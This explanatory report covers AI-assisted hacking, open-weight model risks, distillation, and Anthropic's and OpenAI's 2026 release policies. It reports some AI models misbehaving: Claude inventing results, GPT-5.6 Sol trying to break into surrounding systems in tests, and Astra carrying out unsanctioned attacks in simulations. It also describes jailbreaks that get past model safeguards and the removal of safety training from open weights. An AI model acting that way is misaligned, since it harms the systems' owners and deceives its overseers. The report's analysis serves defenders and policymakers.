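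Anthropic describes the main change as economic, because AI lowers the cost of an attack without much affecting what it can earn. Suppose that breaking into a small accounting firm takes a skilled criminal two weeks, which the criminal values at $8,000. One attempt in ten succeeds and brings in $20,000, so the average return is $2,000 and the criminal leaves the firm alone. If an AI agent can make the attempt for $100, the average return is $400 even if it succeeds only once in 50 attempts, which is four times the cost. The firm was safe only because attacking it was unprofitable, and AI can remove that protection without any new kind of attack.

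Attackers still use old methods, and old defences still work against them. Installing updates promptly would have protected a website against exploit_agent, which attacked flaws that already had patches. But defenders have less time to install updates, and the Russian group's self-repairing malware suggests that products which recognise known malware will protect people for shorter periods.

OpenAI also based its judgement on what it had seen on its own service by the autumn of 2025. Anthropic detected the Chinese campaign in mid-September and reported it publicly in November, so that judgement may have been slightly out of date for the industry as a whole when OpenAI published it.

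### The Binance theft

In September 2026, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said it was safe to assume that all attackers now used AI in some way, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. If he is right, asking how much difference AI made to an attack is more useful than asking whether it was used. That difference is hard to establish, even for a theft that investigators have examined closely.

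In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's own investigation, which Futurism reported in November, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

The security executive Ori Segal disagreed with that reading in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026). He pointed out that the AI tool belonged to Binance and argued that the other steps didn't need AI at all. In his view, the novelty was that the victim had AI. If he is right, the theft would be a warning about what companies let their own AI tools do, but little evidence of how much AI helps hackers.

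We can't attribute the loss to AI without knowing whether the thieves could have succeeded without the tool. They had spent months preparing and might have found another way in, or the tool may have been the one weakness that made the theft possible. Anyone compiling a list of incidents has to decide whether to count the case as an AI attack, and the choice has a large effect on the totals. The $6.3 billion is about seven times the losses in all the complaints mentioning AI that the FBI's internet crime centre received in 2025. A list that includes Binance will therefore show a very large increase in AI crime, even if the rise without it may be modest.

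### Can anyone check the companies' reports?

Critics say that outsiders can't verify these reports and that AI companies benefit from publishing them. After Anthropic announced the Chinese campaign, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused people seeking regulatory capture (rules shaped by companies to suit themselves) of scaring the public with dubious studies so that regulation would wipe out open-source models.

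The complaint about checking is partly justified. The full report on the Chinese campaign gave no technical details that other defenders could use to look for the same attackers. Anthropic also first wrote in its summary that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then publicly corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. The original figure may have been hundreds of times too high, and nobody without access to the company's records could have calculated the right one.

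News coverage adds little confirmation. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeats the main figures from the September 2026 report, with Anthropic as its source.

The companies do have something to gain from these reports, because describing how much hackers achieved with a model also advertises the model. Anthropic ended its account of the Chinese campaign by arguing that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced the company's November 2026 findings and promoted a Google security product in the same sentence. Anthropic's September report on misuse also accused seven competitors, all Chinese AI developers, of copying Claude's abilities without permission.

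The companies' supporters can answer that these reports also contain much that embarrasses the companies. Anthropic admitted that its product had helped spies and thieves get into real organisations and that its safeguards had not stopped them in time. It also reported that Claude invented results, which reflects badly on the product. If companies met only suspicion when they published such cases, they might stop publishing them, and security teams would learn less.

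Anthropic's claims have also become somewhat easier to check. Its September 2026 report included technical details for several campaigns, which other security teams can compare with their own records. Microsoft had already described, in July, the method used in the Russian case to steal data from hotel guests. Google's findings are consistent with Anthropic's, although both companies sell AI and might share a bias.

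A victim can confirm that a break-in happened, and a government may know who was behind it, but usually only the attackers and the company that runs the model can see how much of the work the AI did. Microsoft's report therefore supports Anthropic's account of the hotel thefts but doesn't show how far AI was responsible for them. The claim that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, or nearly all of it, matters most here and is the hardest for outsiders to test.

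Companies have good reasons not to publish full records, because doing so could expose victims and teach other criminals. They could let an independent examiner read the records in confidence and report whether the records support the published claims, as an auditor does with a company's accounts. An examiner could determine how much Claude did in the Chinese campaign, but not how many of the same targets the group would have broken into without it.

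## Developers and users who do without safety limits

Anthropic could ban the hackers it caught because they were using a model it hosts. Altman's third worry is about AI that nobody controls in this way. Some developers put few limits on their models, and some users get around the limits that other developers set. The best downloadable models are now only about half a year behind the best hosted ones at hacking, so a careless developer can do more damage than in 2023.

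### Which developers do least

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies from A to F. Seven outside experts judged public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and questionnaire answers from five of the companies. The table gives the overall grades and the two component grades that matter most for misuse. "Risk assessment" covers testing for dangerous abilities, and "safety frameworks" covers the rules a company sets itself for acting on the results.

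| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Own framework published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D- | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | Not a full one |

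Mistral, a French company, did worst. DeepSeek and xAI, the American developer of Grok, also failed, so carelessness isn't limited to one country. xAI has a framework, but the experts found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, and without one a threshold has little effect.

A company that tests its models thoroughly but publishes nothing would still get a poor grade, and the bottom three and Alibaba Cloud did not return the questionnaire. The overall grade also covers things that have little to do with misuse, such as whistleblower protection. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and one of its experts, David Krueger, told OpenAI to stop putting his life at risk. But a strict panel would grade every company strictly, so strictness doesn't easily explain the gap between the top three companies and the rest.

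One developer without safety limits can lead several more careful ones to loosen theirs. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach a danger line, and that some cite what competitors do.

### Why limits on a downloaded model don't last

People who download a model can run it without filters or monitoring. Its refusals are trained into the weights, but anyone who has the weights can change them with further training.

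Removing the limits is also cheap. In a November 2026 report, two committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives put the cost for GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, at a few thousand dollars in computing (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). By comparison, OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that building a highly capable model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, did take some precautions. It warned in August that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The journalists Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. Z.ai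 said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but those systems are not part of the weights.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safety training in between 64% and 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so a reader might discount the comparison.

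But other testers found similar results with other Chinese open-weight models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the safeguards of the earlier GLM-5.2 allowed it to help develop exploits. In tests by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks involving offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

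### How far behind the open-weight models are

Researchers measure the lag by finding an older closed model that scores about the same as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. For example, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on separate hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in February.

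Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates for general ability and hacking. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
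| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Open-weight models may lag further behind on private benchmarks, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. The shortest estimates of the lag may therefore be a little too short.

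For hacking, the lag also depends on the length of the task. UK AISI found a lag of four to five months on separate tasks, compared with the seven months already mentioned for the 32-step attack "The Last Ones", although it has fewer tests of long attacks and trusts them less. In July, the two governments' institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on the same attack (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps, so Kimi K3 was a little over five months behind by this measure.

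GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap further in writing exploits. Fasano and colleagues judged that it could build complete exploits without human help, as Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Epoch AI's estimate of a six- to seven-month lag is for the same model. If Epoch AI counted back from the release in August, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Both findings can be right, because a model can catch up at writing exploits and still trail on a broader set of tests. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of its 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, though still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

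About half a year is thus a reasonable estimate of closed models' head start in hacking, close to the six months that the earlier model assumed. But this estimate describes the past, and closed models made an unusually large jump in April 2026. UK AISI cautioned that its results could not show whether open-weight models would repeat that jump.

An attacker may also care more about price than capability. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated attack cost UK AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model was clearly weaker, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

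### American companies that use Chinese models

Two Republican House committee chairmen spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee found that companies from start-ups to the largest corporations use them because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American models. The chairmen also found that this use is hard to track, since a company can download a model, rename it and build it into another product.

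Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, gives ordinary businesses as examples: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen on computers in the United States, and one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

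The chairmen compare this with the spread of cheap network equipment from Huawei, which later cost Congress $5 billion to replace. Their 12 recommendations include supporting American open-weight models and barring Chinese ones from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

Most of this is about dependence rather than misuse. A chatbot that helps a guest change a booking harms nobody, and criminals could still download Qwen if Airbnb stopped using it. Such use also brings the developers little money directly, since Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any of them. However, the chairmen warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. That would be a serious problem if a developer had done it deliberately, and it is a good reason to keep poorly understood models out of power stations.

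Their example closest to Altman's worry is from South Korea, where an attacker broke into several of the largest banks and other financial institutions within days in early autumn 2026. According to the public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. It is unknown whether the attacker could have done it as easily with a different model.

### Copying a model through its answers

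In distillation, a developer sends one model, the "teacher", a large number of questions and trains another, the "student", to produce similar answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make a smaller version that is cheaper to run. Distillation becomes illicit when a rival distills a company's model secretly and without permission.

Anthropic gives figures for five of the seven Chinese developers it accuses of doing this to Claude. The figures cover periods of different lengths, so the last column of the table gives a daily average for each developer.

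| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

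The totals don't measure how much each developer learned, because not every exchange provided new material. Most of Zhipu's, for example, were used to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. One of those customers was working with data from a Russian defence agency and presumably didn't mean to send it to an American company.

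Anthropic's descriptions of these cases include no replies from the companies, and only Anthropic holds the records behind its numbers. In June, researchers at the security firm Graphistry had suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of two American models, and Z.ai did not respond when asked about it, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The lack of a response doesn't show that the claim is true. The House Select Committee on China noted that in an April memo the White House made a similar accusation against foreign entities based mainly in China, but the White House may have relied on what American developers told it. Google has caught private companies and researchers from all over the world, not just China, trying to copy Gemini.

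A model trained to copy another model's answers mostly doesn't inherit its safety limits. The filters and account monitoring around a hosted model are not part of its answers, so the copy can't learn them. The copy could learn to refuse if its training material included refusals, but the developer chooses that material and has little reason to keep them. Anthropic's own research found that distilling a leading model can help another model acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the copied answers hardly touch on those subjects.

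A model's safeguards can still make its abilities harder to copy. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking ability before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because of Fable's safeguards and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model.

Z.ai's progress bears on the claim that others will build such models anyway. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos Preview, which the public couldn't use, yet a Z.ai model matched its ability to build exploits within five months. Keeping Mythos Preview private evidently didn't prevent this. But if Anthropic is right about Z.ai, the company had help from other American models that were on general sale, so we can't tell how long it would have taken without them.

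### False identities and stolen accounts

A developer can ban an account, but the person behind it may have another. Anthropic describes services that use thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards to resell access to Claude in places where the company doesn't offer it. When Anthropic banned a pool of almost 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool.

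Criminals also steal access from paying customers. A company that builds Claude or Gemini into its own software gets a key, a kind of password that lets the software use the model at the company's expense. Google reports a thriving black market in stolen keys. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The thief at first looks to the developer like a customer with a good payment record, and the developer can detect the theft only from unusual requests.

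Other criminals buy a finished product. An underground service called Xanthorox advertised itself as a custom-built, "self-hosted AI" for writing malware and deceptive emails. Google investigated and found that Xanthorox had no model of its own and ran on several commercial ones, including Gemini, so its customers still depended on companies like Google. Google then disabled the accounts involved.

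People with honest accounts may not need any of this, since testers still find ways past leading models' safeguards.

### The case for open weights

OpenAI acknowledged in its 2024 comment that open weights had helped academic researchers study the insides of AI models, and some of UK AISI's safety research requires them. Open weights also protect customers from a developer changing a hosted model, raising its price or withdrawing it, because a downloaded copy stays as it is. The low prices attract small businesses and universities as well as attackers.

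Defenders also benefit from open-weight models. Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first one it would recommend for security work close to the leading standard, and Hugging Face has used it in its own defence, according to The Next Web. A cautious hosted model may refuse to discuss malware that a hospital technician finds in the records of a break-in, and an open-weight model is less likely to refuse. The House Select Committee on China wrote that defenders should not have to choose between expensive or restricted American models and Chinese ones.

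Attackers get the same model as defenders, and they may be able to use it faster. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. Better access for defenders does not help much until users can install the fixes.

Supporters of open weights often argue that a new release adds little to what people can already download. This is a poor defence for the first developer to reach a dangerous level, but a better one for those who follow. Before GLM-5.3, the most capable open-weight model in the government tests was Kimi K3. In UK AISI and CAISI's 41 tests of exploit development, Kimi K3 never produced the most serious kind of exploit, while the leading closed models did so in 20 on average. GLM-5.3 therefore seems to have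 made a new ability available to everyone. A second open-weight model that was equally good would add much less.

OpenAI's main counterargument comes from a case in early 2024, when it worked with Microsoft to cut off several groups of state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI argued that it could not have done this with open weights, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware. This is plainly true of the models they had been using. It is less clear how much the ban hurt the hackers, because they may have opened new accounts or switched to a weaker model.

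Hosting a model also lets its developer see how people misuse it, which may matter more than the bans. Nearly everything in the companies' threat reports comes from requests that a developer could read, so nobody could write such a report about people who run Qwen at home.

### Why attackers still used American models

Many of the propagandists, fraudsters and hackers in the companies' reports used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, although they could have downloaded a model that nobody monitors. This is partly because the companies mostly see misuse of their own models. If 500 hackers use Claude and 500 run a downloaded model, and Anthropic catches 100 of the Claude users, its report will describe those 100 and none of the others. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi relied partly on DeepSeek and Qwen, and OpenAI learned of this only because someone involved also used ChatGPT.

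That doesn't explain why anybody chose a model whose owner might report them. One likely reason is quality, since Google found that criminals struggle to develop their own models and rely on mature commercial ones. The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware, or a company willing to rent it out. Many of these people may not have minded the safeguards, because a request to translate a letter or fix a program usually looks innocent, and a ban is a minor nuisance to someone with a stock of stolen keys.

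In the known cases, people who misused models with safety limits have so far mattered more than developers who set no limits. This could change quickly. Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus were capable enough for the hackers in Anthropic's September report, and CAISI rated GLM-5.2, which anyone has been able to download since the summer, as similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking. A hacker whom Anthropic bans from Opus 4.6 can therefore switch to a model of about the same ability whose use no company monitors. If many do so, companies will catch fewer attackers, and their reports could show misuse falling while it is growing.

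## Release decisions from GPT-2 to 2026 and what followed

If hackers can soon download a model nearly as good as the best hosted ones, a developer that withholds its own model mainly decides who gets its capabilities first. OpenAI and Anthropic have made that decision in very different ways since 2019. Each release happened only once, so nobody can observe how much misuse a different decision would have caused. But we can see what the companies feared, what they held back and for how long, and how soon others caught up.

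### GPT-2 and the quarrel over its meaning

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write fake news articles, impersonate others and automate spam, so it published only a small version. Nolan recalled in 2025 that a few news outlets got limited access to a demonstration. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

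GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs, but longer texts often turned into nonsense. Many academic researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

In November 2019, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Perhaps GPT-2 was never very dangerous, or the slow release gave people time to prepare, or nobody noticed the misuse. The restriction was achieving less by then, because two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own model of the same size in August.

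The 2025 quarrel over GPT-2 began when OpenAI cited it as an example of treating AI systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI said this caution made sense when it expected AGI to arrive suddenly, because practising on weak systems would have been the only way to prepare.

Miles Brundage, who took part in the discussions about GPT-2's release, said none of the caution was based on expecting a sudden break in AI progress. He called the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He also said many security experts had thanked the company at the time.

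The order of events supports Brundage, since OpenAI released GPT-2 gradually, in four sizes over nine months. The motives are harder to establish because colleagues can support the same plan for different reasons. The dispute matters for later decisions. If the GPT-2 release was an early example of iterative deployment, that policy can include withholding a finished model from the public for most of a year. But if it reflected an outdated way of thinking, the next person at OpenAI who proposes such a delay will have a harder time justifying it.

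### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and controlled access through a waiting list, which it removed in November 2021. ChatGPT opened a year later without one. OpenAI withheld only the model's weights and relied on safeguards to limit misuse.

OpenAI later described ChatGPT's release as a "Rorschach test". People who expected AI to advance in sudden leaps thought the release was bad for safety, while those who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn. OpenAI learned a lot about misuse from the launch, which also helped set off a rush of spending. Mowshowitz called it a starting gun for that rush. A slower launch might have delayed the spending, or another company might have set it off a few months later.

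### Mythos Preview, for selected defenders only

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because it feared that attackers would use the model to find and exploit flaws in important software. It gave access only to roughly 50 organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the aim as securing the world's most critical software before anyone can turn increasingly capable models against it.

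On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, so their repairs would protect those others too. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the most advanced security tools, far more than had joined as partners.

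In the same announcement, Anthropic said a general release would need much stronger safeguards, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them yet. A week later, on 9 June, it said its safeguards were now strong enough and released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic had been improving the safeguards for months, and in the month before the launch it doubled the number of people working on them. It did not explain in either statement what changed in that week.

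### Fable 5 and its filters

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has filters that screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model through its answers. When a filter flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user is told. Mythos 5 has no hacking filters, and Anthropic offered it only to Glasswing partners at first.

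Anthropic set the filters to block some requests that were probably harmless. If a filter blocked only requests that were clearly part of an attack, anyone who got slightly past it would find something dangerous. If it also blocks ordinary questions, such as why a program crashes, someone who gets slightly past it may get only harmless answers. The disadvantage is that the filter can also block honest programmers, who ask many such questions.

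Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a contest looking for a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, and found none. The UK's AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic by letter to stop foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

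The letter gave no specific reasons, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave a fuller account. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that got it to identify several software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that several could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration.

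If those test results are accurate, the order barely reduced what attackers could do. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a financial interest in resuming sales. The tests also covered only what Amazon's researchers had found, and officials may have worried about what else the method could unlock.

The order also affected defenders, because Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5. They could presumably go back to Mythos Preview, since the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*, about 100 security researchers signed an open letter arguing that the restriction took the best models from defenders without removing any real risk.

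On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the restriction on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers expanded access to its most capable models before release. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. The scale would rate a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's method would score low on added ability if weaker models could do the same things.

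The episode provides little evidence about whether Fable 5 had been contributing to misuse. Eighteen days is too short to show a trend in attacks, and the weaker Claude models that hackers were using stayed available throughout.

### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a programme for vetted defenders on 5 February, two months before Glasswing, along with $10 million in credits for defensive work. A request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" can come from a programmer fixing her own software or from a thief who has copied someone else's, so OpenAI planned to base access partly on who was asking. It offered enhanced abilities to users who verified their identity, and security teams that needed more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only programme.

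OpenAI expected many models with strong hacking ability, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon, and it wanted defenders to benefit first. Altman later described getting such models to defenders quickly as an expansion of iterative deployment. Glasswing was also a gradual release, but it started with a short list of organisations selected by Anthropic, while OpenAI let people apply.

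On 22 June, OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for verified defenders doing authorised work. That month it also released GPT-5.6 Sol, at first to only 20 government-approved partners. The US government had asked OpenAI to limit the model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

In August, OpenAI divided its vetted access program, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the surrounding filters against hacking. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to find unknown flaws, build exploits and refuse fewer risky requests. Members must prove their identity, accept monitoring and make legal declarations about how they will use the models.

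Companies such as IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco may build the models into products for their own customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. This could help a small hospital that would never apply to Daybreak directly. It also means OpenAI depends on those companies to notice if one of their customers is a criminal.

### The delay of Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

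Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber. That looked like a contradiction, but OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6-Cyber one level below critical.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra reached the critical level and that its new safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later it gave the model to a limited number of Daybreak organisations and promised it to paying customers and developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Astra's most advanced hacking abilities remained limited to a small group of testers.

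OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first warning. It said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks but did not say when it had planned to launch, so we can't tell how much of the 27 days was delay. Daybreak organisations got access only days before paying customers. OpenAI was therefore relying on safeguards to make the public version safe, and hardly at all on giving defenders time.

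OpenAI's own tests also didn't reliably predict how Astra would behave. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Yet in AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks were a fault of the model rather than misuse, but they support the claim that a developer can't foresee everything in its own laboratory. A test based on a past incident may mainly show that the developer has fixed that particular problem.

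### Anthropic's pause in November

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was pausing the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He also said it would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

The release pause has more to do with misuse than the training delay does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) tied the pause to improvements in the filters that are supposed to prevent misuse. The training delay was meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. No incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

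Less than six months before the pause, Anthropic had judged its filters good enough to put Fable 5 on general sale. The pause shows that Anthropic no longer expected a new model to be ready for the public if its filters were only as good as the last model's. This does not mean the judgement about Fable 5 was wrong, because a stronger model may need better filters.

Amodei considered a six-week training delay "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The pause on releasing the next Claude could last longer, since it depends on better filters rather than a date. It is too recent to have had an observable effect on misuse. Attackers can still use the models already on sale, and people who wanted the new model can buy from a competitor.

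### The two policies compared

By the autumn of 2026, the two companies' policies had become much more alike. Both sold a filtered model to the public and gave vetted defenders a less restricted one. They had differed most clearly in the spring, when Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public entirely for nine weeks while OpenAI continued to offer both public models and vetted access. The table compares what is known about the results.

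| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| How many defenders got access? | About 50 organisations in April and about 150 more from June | 20 partners for GPT-5.6 Sol at first, with no total given when it announced its vetted programme in February |
| How soon did others match it? | GPT-5.5 did about as well on one simulated attack within ten weeks, and an open-weight model matched its exploit-writing within five months | Claude Mythos 5 was about level with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same attack, and both appeared in June |
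| How many flaws did people fix? | 75 of 530 serious flaws reported to open-source projects by 22 May | More than 70,000 findings marked as fixed by June |
| How often did safeguards get in the way? | In under 5% of Fable 5 sessions | GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced hacking requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% in Daybreak Blue |

On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Within about three months, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. This was only one model matching one ability, less than Anthropic had predicted, but it cut defenders' head start in exploit-writing to roughly five months.

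The slow pace of repairs suggests that five months is not long. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 in open-source software alone, and people had confirmed 1,094 of those as serious, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities*. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75, according to an account on longform.social. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches.

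If maintainers kept patching at their average pace since April, the other 455 flaws would take them about nine more months. This estimate is rough because Anthropic didn't report all 530 flaws on the first day and maintainers may have become faster. But it suggests that when volunteers have to repair the flaws, finding them early gives much less protection than it seems to.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives a lower rate because it includes minor flaws. Maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. If the 75 serious patches are among those 97, maintainers had fixed about 14% of the serious flaws and only 2% of the others, sensibly giving priority to the serious ones. The alliance also says that less than 1% of all the flaws found had been patched, which is misleading because that total includes flaws in partners' own software, while the 97 patches are only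 for open-source projects.

The two companies' totals don't show which policy prevented more attacks. OpenAI's total of 70,000 looks far better, and TestingCatalog reports another 500,000 findings that software automatically detected as fixed, but a "finding" may be trivial, and a company can repair its own code without waiting for a volunteer. Neither company's totals measure whether repairs reached users before attackers exploited the flaws.

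Anthropic's figure of under 5% for interrupted sessions covers all Fable 5 users, most of whom don't work in security, so the rate for security researchers could be much higher. If researchers accounted for two of every 100 sessions, and the filters interrupted both of those and one other, the average would be only 3%, although the researchers would never get the full model for their work.

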